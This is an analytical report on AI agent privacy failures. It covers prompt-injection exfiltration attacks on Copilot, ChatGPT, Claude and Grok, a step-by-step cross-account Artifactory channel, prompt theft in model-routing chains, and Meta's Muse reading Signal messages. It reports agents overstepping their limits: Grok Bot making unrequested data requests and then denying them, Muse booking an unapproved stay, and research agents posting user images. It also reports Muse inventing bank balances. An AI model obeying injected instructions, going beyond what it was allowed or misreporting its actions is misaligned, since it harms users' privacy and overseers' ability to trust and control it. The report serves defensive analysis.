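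The victim only had to receive the email and later ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so nothing in the answer showed where the instructions had come from. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their subtitle. The known thefts were tests on a real product, and Microsoft reported no exploitation against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. These scores rate the vulnerability and are not evidence of an incident.

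Reprompt, an attack that the security company Varonis found in the consumer version of Copilot, required the victim to click a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained a prompt that Copilot ran as if the user had typed it. Varonis' *Reprompt* explains that Copilot's protection against leaks covered only the first web request, so an instruction to do everything twice got the data out on the second request. The attacker's server then sent Copilot further questions based on its answers. The attack needed no connector, because Copilot already had access to information such as the user's name, location and recent conversations. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026. Varonis describes only its own tests of the attack.

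The Hacker News attributes Reprompt to the model's inability to tell a user's instructions from those in outside data. This explains why the model answered the later questions, which came from the attacker's server, but not why it obeyed the opening prompt. That prompt arrived through the user's own input box, so even a model that distinguished perfectly between the two sources would have obeyed it. To prevent this, the website should not run a prompt just because it is in a link.

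Varonis has since found two more attacks of this type. SearchLeak, which it disclosed in June 2026, affected the search feature of the business version. It could reach anything the signed-in user could, including one-time login codes in the inbox. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes a route for getting data out much like EchoLeak's, in which an approved Microsoft service, this time Bing's image search, fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft had closed a similar route through another of its services in 2025. It has mitigated SearchLeak and says it has no evidence of malicious use.

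CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot, exposed connected Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar accounts. The final repair came on 18 August, according to *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data* (Kantra, 2026). Breached.Company reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

There is less published evidence on Claude. In January 2026 The Hacker News listed Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, among seven products with indirect prompt injection flaws that could leak data. The entry includes no information about who found the flaw, whether it was fixed or whether anyone was harmed, so it is evidence only that the flaw existed.

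*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the security company Manifold Security demonstrated an attack on Claude for Chrome, which lets Claude operate the user's browser. A hostile extension that the user had already installed in the same browser could start one of Claude's built-in tasks and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking. Claude for Chrome failed to check whether a click had really come from the user. This is a different weakness from the one in ShadowLeak, and teaching a model to ignore suspicious text would not fix it.

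Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that an ordinary request to summarise a web page could send a user's Grok chat history to an attacker, with no click or warning. The page disguised its instructions so that Grok's filters could not read them. The report's evidence consists of the security company's own tests. Adversa AI told xAI about the flaw in June 2026 and could still reproduce the theft on 19 August. It published a warning before the flaw was fixed so that others could watch for attempts, but withheld the working attack.

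### Few attacks or few detections?

All the known thefts in these cases are demonstrations by researchers. This may be because criminals rarely attempt such thefts, or because they succeed without anyone noticing.

Two published claims of real theft are weakly supported. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that data thefts "had already occurred" before the repair. However, an AI system generated that summary, and Radware's own account describes only demonstrations. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* quotes a claim that attackers are "already exploiting" the blind spot in the cloud, but Radware's technical reports on ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent contain no such case.

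Attacks are probably rare. Criminals have easier methods, and the scans of the public web found few attempts to extract data. Researchers also usually publish an attack only after the flaw is fixed, so criminals who read about it are too late to copy it.

That protection is imperfect, because a criminal may find the same flaw independently while it is still open. Willison wrote in June 2025 that vendors had promptly fixed almost all the flaws he had listed. The later record is more mixed:

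| Flaw | Product | What the victim had to do | Reported | Repaired | Time open after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask a question that brought up the email | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | Ask for research on the inbox | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks |
| Reprompt | Copilot, consumer version | Click a link | August 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 months |
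| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | Ask for any task involving Gmail | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 days |
| CoSnitch | Copilot, consumer version | Click a link | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |
| Grok chat-history flaw | Grok | Ask for a summary of a web page | June 2026 | Still open on 19 August 2026 | At least 7 weeks |

Some thefts may also have gone unnoticed. A ShadowLeak victim would have received a normal report, and her employer would have had no record of the transfer. If a criminal later used her details for fraud, she would have had little reason to suspect ChatGPT, since such details leak from many places. A stolen login code would be equally hard to trace, because the break-in that followed would look like any other.

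A company's statement that it has seen no attacks is therefore better evidence when the company could have detected them. A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company had not seen anyone exploit ShadowLeak. But Radware also says the theft is invisible from outside OpenAI, so we would expect it to have seen nothing either way. Microsoft's statements about EchoLeak and SearchLeak are stronger evidence, because Microsoft operates both Copilot and the services through which the data left. They would be stronger still if Microsoft had published how it searched and how far back its logs went.

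The absence of known victims is better evidence against large campaigns than against small ones. If a criminal sent an injection to a million mailboxes, mail filters and security researchers would probably find some of the copies. An attacker who sent one well-written email to each of five executives might leave no trace that anyone would look for. So mass theft by these methods has probably not happened yet, but nobody outside the providers can say much about targeted theft.

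The providers could narrow the uncertainty by searching their records after each repair. ZombieAgent should be easy to recognise, because few legitimate tasks require an agent to open dozens of nearly identical addresses in a row. In its comment to The Record about ShadowLeak, OpenAI thanked researchers for their work and did not mention any search for earlier victims. Even a thorough search would miss some customers, because a provider that has promised not to store prompts and responses after answering (zero data retention) may have nothing left to examine.

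## Data that crosses between accounts, systems and companies

Private data can leak even if nobody tricks the agent. Providers hold many people's data on the same machines, publish some of it when users ask them to, train models on some of it, and may send it to other companies for processing. A fault in any of these arrangements can expose data that the agent itself handled properly. Without the user's permission, data should not cross the boundaries:

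- between accounts, where one user might see another's data
- between private and public pages, where a search engine might list a conversation that the user meant for a friend
- between the service and the provider's research, where data kept for training should go no further
- between companies, where the one that receives a request passes it to another that runs the model

Engineers call the separation between accounts "isolation". The boundaries between systems and between companies depend more on what the user agreed to, so it can be harder to tell whether they have failed.

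### Mixed-up replies in 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and published an explanation four days later. The fault involved Redis, software that keeps frequently needed data in memory to save servers from fetching it from the main database every time.

ChatGPT's servers kept a pool of open connections to Redis and used each one for many users in turn. Replies came back in the order of the requests, so a server treated the next reply on a connection as the answer to the request it had just sent. But if a server cancelled a request after sending it and before reading the reply, that reply stayed in the queue and was matched to the next request on the connection, made for a different user. Usually the stray reply was the wrong type of data and caused an error. If it was the right type,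 the server accepted it and showed one user's data to another.

The bug was in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI used to communicate with Redis. That morning, a change OpenAI made to its servers caused a surge in cancelled requests, which made the mix-ups much more frequent.

Some users may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. OpenAI found that the bug might have shown other users the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry date of a card, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that the number of subscribers whose details another user actually saw was extremely low.

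In March 2023, a cache fault in ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and account details to other users, with no attacker involved. OpenAI added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it, which is a good repair because it works however the replies get out of order. The exposure was limited to conversations and account details because ChatGPT could not yet read anyone's mailbox. The same fault in an agent with connectors could expose a stranger's mail or, as some Muse users suspected, bank balances.

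### A package store that every container could write to

ChatGPT runs code for its users in containers that OpenAI isolates from one another. In September 2026, Check Point reported that containers belonging to different accounts could still exchange data.

The containers had no ordinary access to the internet, but programs often need software packages written by other people. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, OpenAI considered direct internet access too risky and supplied the packages through an internal store, which ran a product called Artifactory. All the containers could contact this store, although they could not contact each other.

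Artifactory lets users attach short labels, called properties, to the files it stores. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the credentials in each container let it change some of these properties as well as download packages. Check Point wrote a test property from one account and read it from another. Data too long for one property could be split into pieces and reassembled at the other end.

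The researchers then used this channel to read a test victim's mail:

1. The attacker's container wrote a task into the store, such as fetching messages from Gmail.
2. The victim's chat received an instruction to check the store. This could come from a shared conversation, a prompt that the victim had copied, or a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that another user has set up).
3. The victim asked ChatGPT an ordinary question. ChatGPT answered it, but also read the task and used the victim's Gmail connector to carry it out.
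4. ChatGPT wrote the messages into the store, and the attacker's container read them there.

All this happened in a single turn of the conversation. ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* reports that the only visible sign was a small notice reading "Talked to Gmail". This might have seemed odd to a user who had not asked about her mail, if she noticed it.

The 2023 bug could show a user's data to a stranger even if neither did anything unusual. The Artifactory flaw could be exploited only if a prepared instruction first reached the victim's chat, so an attacker could not simply pick an account and read its mail. The attack combined prompt injection with a new route for getting data out. OpenAI's check on web addresses, which it had strengthened after ShadowLeak, would not have stopped the attack, because the data left through the store instead.

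Gulf News' *ChatGPT security flaw raises concerns over private data* describes the attack as a proof of concept and does not report that anyone used it against real users. OpenAI confirmed it had shut down the Artifactory installation. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* reports that the channel was already gone by the time Check Point finished its report.

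In March, Check Point Research had disclosed a hidden outbound channel in the same environment. An attacker could also use the channel to run commands remotely inside the container.

### Why the walls did not hold

Two containers are isolated if nothing that happens in one can affect what the other reads. Blocking connections between them is not enough. If container A can write to a service and container B can read from it, A can send B a message. If B can also write to the service and A can read from it, B can reply. Neither container has bypassed any access controls, because both have permission to use the service.

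An engineer who checks only whether container A can connect to container B will conclude that they are isolated. To find the gap, she has to list every service that both can reach and check what each container can change there. This is difficult in practice because a product like Artifactory has many features unrelated to delivering packages. OpenAI needed Artifactory for downloads, but the data leaked through its labels.

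The simplest fix is to give the containers read-only credentials. The provider could also run a separate store for each account, which costs more, or have the store record which account wrote each property and hide that property from all other accounts. The last option is essentially the ownership check that OpenAI added to its cache in 2023.

Read-only access might still leave a narrower channel between containers. If a store saves a copy of each requested package to speed up later requests, one container could request an obscure package, and another could tell from the response time whether anyone had already requested it. Each package would convey only one bit, but the containers could use more packages to send longer messages. Nobody has reported such a channel in ChatGPT. Engineers try to reduce what containers share because it is very hard to prove that a shared service carries no messages.

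Check Point demonstrated the flaw only in ChatGPT but warns that other companies' assistants may have the same weakness. This is plausible because every provider that runs users' code needs a way to supply software packages.

### Conversations in search results

Shared conversations, one of the ways to deliver Check Point's attack, had caused a different problem a year earlier. ChatGPT and Grok let users share a conversation by creating a web page with a copy of it. The page's address is too long to guess, but anyone who has it can read the page without a password. Search engines generally leave a page out of their results if its operator has marked it for exclusion.

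At the end of July 2025, the magazine Fast Company reported that shared ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google search results. It found about 4,500 of them, some with intimate details about people's health and relationships. The users had created the shared pages and ticked a box to make them discoverable. Smaller text below the box mentioned web searches. OpenAI withdrew the option almost immediately. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a short-lived experiment that had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

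Three weeks later Forbes reported that Google had listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. They included medical questions, uploaded documents and at least one password. Grok's share button created a page that search engines could list, without warning the user or offering a choice.

Whether a user lost confidentiality depends on who could read the conversation and whether the user had agreed to that. Many people would call these incidents design errors and not breaches, because nobody broke into either service, but "design error" describes only the cause.

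By this test, Grok's case was an incident. A user who sends a link to a friend accepts that the friend may forward it, but has not agreed to let strangers find the conversation by searching for its subject. The ChatGPT case is less clear because its users had ticked the box. Those who understood it got what they asked for, but there is no way to count those who thought they were only creating a link. Stuckey's explanation suggests that OpenAI thought there were too many of them.

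Withdrawing the option could not delete copies that other people had already made. In August 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of the shared ChatGPT conversations, many times the number Fast Company had found.

### Users' images on public hosting sites

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting websites. These agents were not working for the users. *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the agents apparently found the images in OpenAI's training data.

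The agents posted the images at unlisted links. As with a shared conversation, anyone with the link can open the image, but a stranger is unlikely to find it. OpenAI called the posting an accident. By the time of its announcement, it had persuaded the hosting companies to remove most of the images and was still working on the rest. It has not said which sites hosted them, or whether the images were photographs of real people or pictures that users had generated with AI, so it is impossible to judge how serious the harm was.

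The affected users had authorised OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error*. Some may have done so only by leaving a setting unchanged, since it was on by default for consumer accounts when OpenAI introduced it in April 2023. Permission to train a model on an image does not include permission to publish it. OpenAI accepted this and said the posting was "not an appropriate use of this data".

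OpenAI had put the images through a privacy filter before using them. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users*, the filter removes names, contact information and metadata (details stored with a file, such as the time and place of a photograph). OpenAI said it could no longer link the images to the users.

Removing the account name from a photograph gives users only limited protection, because the face is still there and a friend would recognise the person. A photographed letter might show an address. A filter can look for such details, but OpenAI did not answer when the news agency AFP asked whether any of the images showed identifiable people or sensitive data.

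The same process also kept the users from finding out. OpenAI said it could not notify them because its "technical approach and privacy policy" prevented it from reconnecting the images with the people who provided them. PetaPixel adds that OpenAI declined to explain how it knew the images came from users. The training files may have recorded that an image came from a ChatGPT user but not which one.

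OpenAI's explanation combines two reasons with different consequences. If it has destroyed every record that could identify the users, it cannot identify them. If only the policy prevents it from doing so, it might be able to compare the 53 images with those still stored in users' accounts. That would mean searching private conversations to undo a privacy measure, and some users would object to the search more than to the leak. OpenAI could instead let worried users submit an image for comparison, though few would know to ask.

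The number of images may grow. OpenAI referred to 53 instances "to date" and expects its review of past agent activity to take months. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working through petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of logs. The known cases happened before August, when OpenAI strengthened the security of its research environment.

### The companies behind a request

Business customers can usually avoid that kind of leak. OpenAI does not train its models on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in. It also promises zero data retention to eligible customers who use its models through their own software (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

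Many requests pass through several companies, and one company's promise does not automatically bind the others. An agent's developer may send requests to a router, a service that offers many models through a single account. The router forwards each request to a host, which runs the model on its own computers, or to a reseller, which passes it on. Each company can normally read the whole prompt.

OpenRouter, the best-known router, offers more than 400 models from over 80 providers. By default it chooses a provider based on factors such as price and uptime, so two identical requests may go to different companies. In *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 estimates from OpenRouter's published figures that its weekly traffic grew about 23-fold in the year to September 2026. 一色 attributes much of the growth to agents and other programs that call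 models repeatedly, although OpenRouter has not confirmed this.

A team at the security company Dragos, led by its chief research officer, HD Moore, sent nearly two million such requests between July and November 2026 to find out where they go. The prompts contained canaries, false secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, including web addresses, logins and keys to accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains that the team put each secret in only one request to one provider, so if somebody later used it, the researchers knew which request had leaked.

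Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports signs that attackers had broken into at least three hosts. In the worst case, the attackers stole a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some within hours, then used the keys to send AWS tens of thousands of requests. They looked for stored files and passwords, tried to activate AI models at the account owner's expense, and added their own users so they could get back in.

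Moore also worked out roughly where the theft had occurred. The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so the attackers must have copied them near the point where requests entered the host's systems. The stolen keys were bait, but real customers' prompts went through the same systems, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

Resellers could keep the prompts that passed through them by ordinary logging, without breaking into anything. Moore's team sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and watched for anyone using the credentials in them. Credentials sent through some resellers were used, and Moore concluded that those resellers had passed prompts to the people who tried them.

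### What zero data retention did not prevent

Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory, which UA.News does not name, opened the secret web addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models from July to October. Moore's team had marked some requests for zero data retention or "no data collection", and among those the share was about two-thirds. The marking evidently gave no protection. Marked requests may have taken different routes, so the higher share does not show that the marking attracted attention. Some American hosts resold the laboratory's models, and requests sent through them led to the same visits.

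A delayed visit to a secret address is better evidence that somebody stored the prompt than an immediate one. Software might open a link automatically while it processes a request, which would be a disclosure but not a failure to delete. Techno-Science reports visits several days after requests made with the zero-retention setting, so somebody must have kept those addresses. In another case, someone in China opened a link 24 days after the request, and several other devices opened it later. Dragos also found one of its links in a company's internal chat in China.

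Zero data retention is a company's promise not to store data after answering. Even if the company keeps that promise, an attacker can still copy a prompt while the host is processing it. Moore also writes that a privacy setting "only binds the first hop", so the next company to receive the data can store it unless it has made the same promise.

OpenRouter discloses in its terms for business customers that some model providers store customers' data or train on it, and that it does not opt customers out itself. It also accepts no liability for errors or misrepresentations in the providers' own terms. Even customers who read all this still have to trust companies they may not know are involved.

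After the study OpenRouter removed three hosts and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the addresses to which it sends requests for particular models), some of them as a precaution. It said that nobody had breached its own systems. Accounts differ on which hosts it removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that OpenRouter and Dragos identified none of them, though it confirms that these three companies published disclosures. ENTER.CO summarises their explanations:

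| Host | How prompts got out | Requests affected | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a password-like credential on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Some for MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 | Samples from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was processing requests | DeepSeek V4 Flash requests from OpenRouter | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
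| Novita | A configuration error sent requests to the model's developer | Some for MiniMax models | 28 May to 11 November |

A strict rule against storing prompts would have prevented the loss at Together AI, because there would have been no samples to download. It would not have stopped the attacker on Phala's server, who could read requests as they arrived. Nobody broke in at Novita, so these three hosts may not be the three where Dragos found signs of a compromise.

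### How far the Dragos findings reach

The study cannot show what share of AI requests leak, because the thefts depended on which hosts the attackers had entered and when. The couple of hundred stolen keys are a tiny fraction of the two million prompts, but customers who used a host while the attackers had access to it faced a far higher risk than that average. Most customers of other hosts may have faced no risk from these attackers.

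Canaries also miss leaks in which nobody uses the stolen secret. They would not have detected an intruder who copied prompts to study a company's plans but never tried the keys. The number of compromised hosts found this way is therefore a minimum.

Most of the evidence concerns hosts and intermediaries, and it does not establish whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keep their promises about data. Moore advises customers who cannot run a model themselves to deal directly with a major provider. This removes the intermediaries, but the customer still depends on the provider's policy, which can change. *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that a change in June 2026 allowed Anthropic to retain customers' data from its Fable model. Anthropic says it does this to check for misuse. A large American utility cancelled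 a planned test of Fable because Anthropic would not irrevocably promise zero data retention.

Messages typed into ChatGPT's own app do not go through OpenRouter. The risk is greater for users of agents that smaller companies build on models from several hosts, because these users usually cannot see which companies receive their data. Agents can also expose more sensitive data than chatbots do. A person may hesitate to paste a password into a prompt, but a coding agent that opens a settings file will send the model whatever is in it, including any keys.

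## When an agent uses access its user did not mean to give

An agent can send private information to the wrong place without an attacker, using only access that its user granted. Whether this is a confidentiality failure depends on who was entitled to the information, which cannot be determined from permission settings alone.

Technical permission means that the operating system or the connected service will allow the agent's request. Informed consent means that the user understood what she was allowing and agreed to it. A use is appropriate if it fits what the people concerned could reasonably expect when they shared the information. Suppose a user lets an agent read her calendar to book a dental check-up, and the agent tells the receptionist that the user is free on Thursday because her divorce hearing has moved. The agent had permission to read the entry, and the user knew that it would,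 but telling the receptionist about the divorce was inappropriate.

Such cases are common with agents because simple tasks need wide access. In Observer's *Signal Chief Meredith Whittaker Sounds Alarm On Agentic A.I.’s Privacy Threat* (2025), Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, gives the example of booking a restaurant, which requires access to the user's calendar, credit card, browser, contacts and messaging apps.

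### How Muse read Signal messages

On 18 November 2026 Reuters published an investigation of Muse, which The Straits Times also carried. Reuters had reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse since its launch in September. Many of the posts came from a group where staff report problems to the team that builds Muse.

One employee wrote that Muse, on her personal phone, had reminded her to answer her sister's Signal message. She said she had not given it access to other apps and did not recall being asked to. A colleague who had also received unexpected messages found that his Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android.

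Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices in a conversation can decrypt its messages. Shivam's *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* explains that this protects a message on its way to the phone, but the phone must decrypt the message to display it. Depending on the user's settings, the text may also appear in a notification, where any app with notification access can read it.

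To find out whether Muse could do what the employee had described, Reuters ran tests with Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that researches the social effects of AI. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on three kinds of device:

- On an Android phone, Muse took the text from push notifications.
- On a Mac, it used accessibility settings, which let software read and operate the screen on behalf of people with disabilities. It went to Signal, took screenshots and extracted the text from the images.
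- An iPhone blocked the same requests.

On the first two devices, Muse bypassed Connector, Meta's tool for linking an app to the agent, and used permissions the user had granted during setup.

The tests show that Muse could reach the messages when asked. They did not reproduce the unprompted reminder, and the evidence for that is the employee's own post. Her account is plausible because her colleague had found the permission that would make it possible. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so the sister's message presumably reached Meta's servers without either woman choosing to send it there. That would be a loss of confidentiality, although nothing suggests that a stranger read the message.

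### Bank balances of unknown origin

Another employee had been getting messages from Muse about fishing weather and tides. In November, Muse added that his Capital One balance was $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance $5,899.57. He had never discussed banking with Muse or connected a bank account, and he feared the figures belonged to someone else. Other staff received messages about childcare requests they had not made and products they had not ordered.

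In one Meta employee's case, Muse offered to write to a seller about collecting a coffee table, then said it had drawn on a conversation that was probably not the employee's, according to UA.News' *Meta employees report possible Muse access to Signal chats*. This is weak evidence of a leak between accounts, because Muse may have invented both the conversation and the explanation.

*'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the explanation that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team gave colleagues in early November. He said that built-in prompts push Muse to contact users between sessions, and that it seemed to be making up messages in response, which tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. This explanation is credible, because a model told to say something useful about a person's life may well invent a bank balance, even one exact to the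 cent, when it has nothing to report.

But a credible mechanism does not show what happened in each case. Ma (2026) writes in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but does not explain who confirmed this or how. Reuters could not determine whether the balances were real. Meta could search for the two figures in the data that Muse held for other users at the time. A match would point to a failure to isolate accounts from each other, while finding no match would make it much more likely that Muse invented the figures. Meta did not mention such a search in its replies to reporters.

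The problem also may not have been brief. In late September, a member of the same team attributed a similar user report to a temporary glitch, which he said Meta had resolved that day. The employee received his bank balances more than a month later.

Some of the posts described actions as well as messages. One employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, which would be a loss of integrity. Others said it had given them made-up prices for things they bought, which cost them money.

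### Meta's defence

Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that the company prioritises safety, tests Muse extensively and keeps improving its protections. He said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, and that Meta had already dealt with them. He also said that Muse has to see and operate users' devices to work for them, and that it can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant.

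Meta also told Ma that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one, and that their reports help the company design privacy safeguards. It said Android users must opt in to notification access, which other apps can request too. Mac users, it said, must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen.

The difference in versions may explain why one employee found notification access on by default, although Meta describes it as a choice. It explains the Reuters test results less convincingly, because the staff of Signal and AI Now do not work for Meta and so presumably used the public app.

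Meta's other points mostly concern technical permission, but a user can click "allow" twice without realising that she has opened her Signal messages to the agent. On Android she might also confuse the permission to read notifications with the much more common one that lets an app display its own. Meta's privacy page adds to the confusion with the line "You set your permissions per connector", quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. A user who reads that and never connects Signal has good reason to think that Muse cannot read her Signal messages.

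Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does. The security technologist Bruce Schneier holds the company that releases an agent responsible, just as a dog's owner is responsible when the dog bites someone. Schneier's position is more convincing than Meta's when the user could not have foreseen what the agent would do, because only the company could have prevented it.

### What Apple, Google and Signal changed

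Apple said it had built its accessibility tools for people with disabilities, and that using them for other purposes could put personal information at risk. In the week of the Reuters report, Apple restricted developers' use of these tools and introduced separate permissions for agents. Reuters judged that these changes effectively blocked the method Muse had used on the Mac.

IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* reports that the change came in the second beta, or test version, of macOS 27.3 on 16 November, and that permissions granted earlier remain in effect. Users who had already approved Muse's access would have to withdraw it themselves.

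Google said it was considering ways to give people more control over agents. Like Meta, it pointed out that users must deliberately grant access to notifications.

Signal announced its own measures on 20 November. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026) objects mainly to the assistants that Apple and Google build into their operating systems, which can capture whatever is on the screen. On iPhones with iOS 27, Signal now blocks screenshots by default. On Android, it turns on a similar block when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Users can turn off either protection.

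These measures would not have stopped Muse in the Reuters tests. On Android, Muse read notifications, which the screenshot block does not cover, and Signal has no dependable way to block screenshots on Mac. Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats* reports that Signal advises Mac users to add Signal to Apple's list of apps that Siri may not read, but that list applies only to Siri.

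| How an agent gets the message | Signal's new measures | The system maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Siri reads the screen of an iPhone | Blocked by default on iOS 27 | Since iOS 27.2, users can exclude chosen apps |
| An assistant reads the screen of an Android phone | Blocked if Signal detects the attempt | Google is considering more controls |
| Muse reads notifications on Android | No effect | Google is considering more controls |
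| Muse uses accessibility tools and screenshots on a Mac | None available | Apple restricted the tools in a beta, but earlier permissions remain |
| An agent opens files stored on the device | No effect | Apple promised more control over access to data on Macs in October |

Whittaker wants developers to have a standard way to mark an app as off limits to agents. AI companies would respect the marking, and operating systems would enforce it. She also wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to document what their agents read, because Signal's engineers have had to spend months working this out.

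Such a standard would close more of these routes than blocking screenshots does, but it would also let developers overrule the owner of the phone, who may want help with her messages. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Whittaker gave the example of Spotify, which would not want other companies to collect its data through a user's agent. Amazon already refuses to let Muse shop on its site. Letting users override the opt-out, as they can with Signal's screenshot setting, would reduce this problem, but it would also expose the other people in the conversation.

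### Grok Bot's unrequested checks

Agents can also go beyond what their users want when they work in the background. NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) describes two agents that made 31 requests in five days for data nobody had asked them to read. The agents ran on the accounts of employees at NewCore, which sells security for AI agents. The employees had connected Grok Bot, xAI's assistant for businesses, to services such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack.

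NewCore routes requests from its employees' agents through a gateway that it also sells to customers. The gateway holds each request until the account's owner approves it by phone, and rejects it after three minutes without an answer. It stopped all 31 requests, so the agents obtained no data. Without the gateway, they would presumably have obtained it.

Both agents first tried to open a calendar about four hours after setup. One agent offered its owner regular check-ins four times in one afternoon. The owner declined each time, and the agent replied that it would stop offering. The next morning it tried to access every app it had been connected to. When its owner asked, it denied making any requests.

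That denial may not have been a deliberate lie. The background checks did not appear in the chat history, so the model answering the question may have had no record of them. Either way, the owner could not learn from the agent what it had done.

xAI's support staff told NewCore that the checks were a built-in feature, meant to find useful work before the user asks. Elbadil's *روبوت «غروك بوت» ينفذ أفعالاً مرفوضة ويتجاهل الأوامر بالتوقف وينكرها* (2026) reports that a notice about the checks appeared during setup and vanished within a minute, without asking for consent. The documentation did not explain that the checks could reach connected apps, according to UA.News' *Grok Bot sent 31 data access requests without user commands*. NewCore contacted xAI on 4 November, and eight days later a switch appeared that lets a team's administrator turn the checks off. They remain on by default.

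NewCore sells a remedy for this problem, so it has a commercial interest in the story. Two accounts in one company are also too few to show how often the checks happen elsewhere. But xAI's product page confirms that the new switch exists, which supports the main finding. NewCore's claim that the requests were "unauthorized" needs qualifying. The agents had technical permission because the owners had connected the apps, but a notice that disappears by itself is a poor basis for informed consent.

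NewCore's two accounts differ on what the owner refused. Its press release says the owner refused an offer to check in regularly four times. Its blog post, as quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, says the owner told the agent four times "not to act on its own". The blog post describes a much clearer prohibition, but most people would expect the checks to stop in either case.

All 31 requests were to read data, according to Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri* (2026), and Elbadil reports that the agent always asked before it wrote anything. Reading can still cause harm, because the provider may keep what the agent reads and unattended reading makes prompt injection easier. Most of the known email attacks on agents worked only after the victim asked the agent a question, but an agent that checks the inbox every few hours may open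 a malicious message while the user is asleep.

Grok Bot has also exposed private information in real use. In October a technology executive connected it to his bank account and later found that it had posted his banking information in a company Slack channel, according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*. Letting the agent see his account did not give it permission to share the information with his colleagues.

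### Privacy as the norms of a setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why the Slack post was wrong. She set it out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). On her view, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, even if it is not secret and its subject does not control every use of it. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her illness with a specialist, but not with her employer.

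Nissenbaum compares a flow of information with those norms by looking at its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality. A change in any of these can violate the norms. When the executive's agent posted to Slack, the information and its subject stayed the same, but the recipients changed from a bank's customer to his colleagues.

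In the Signal case, the employee's sister wrote to one person, on a service people choose because outsiders cannot read messages sent on it. When Muse read the notification, Meta became a second recipient, on terms the sister had never seen. By this test, the employee's permission alone could not make the flow appropriate, because the norms also protect her sister.

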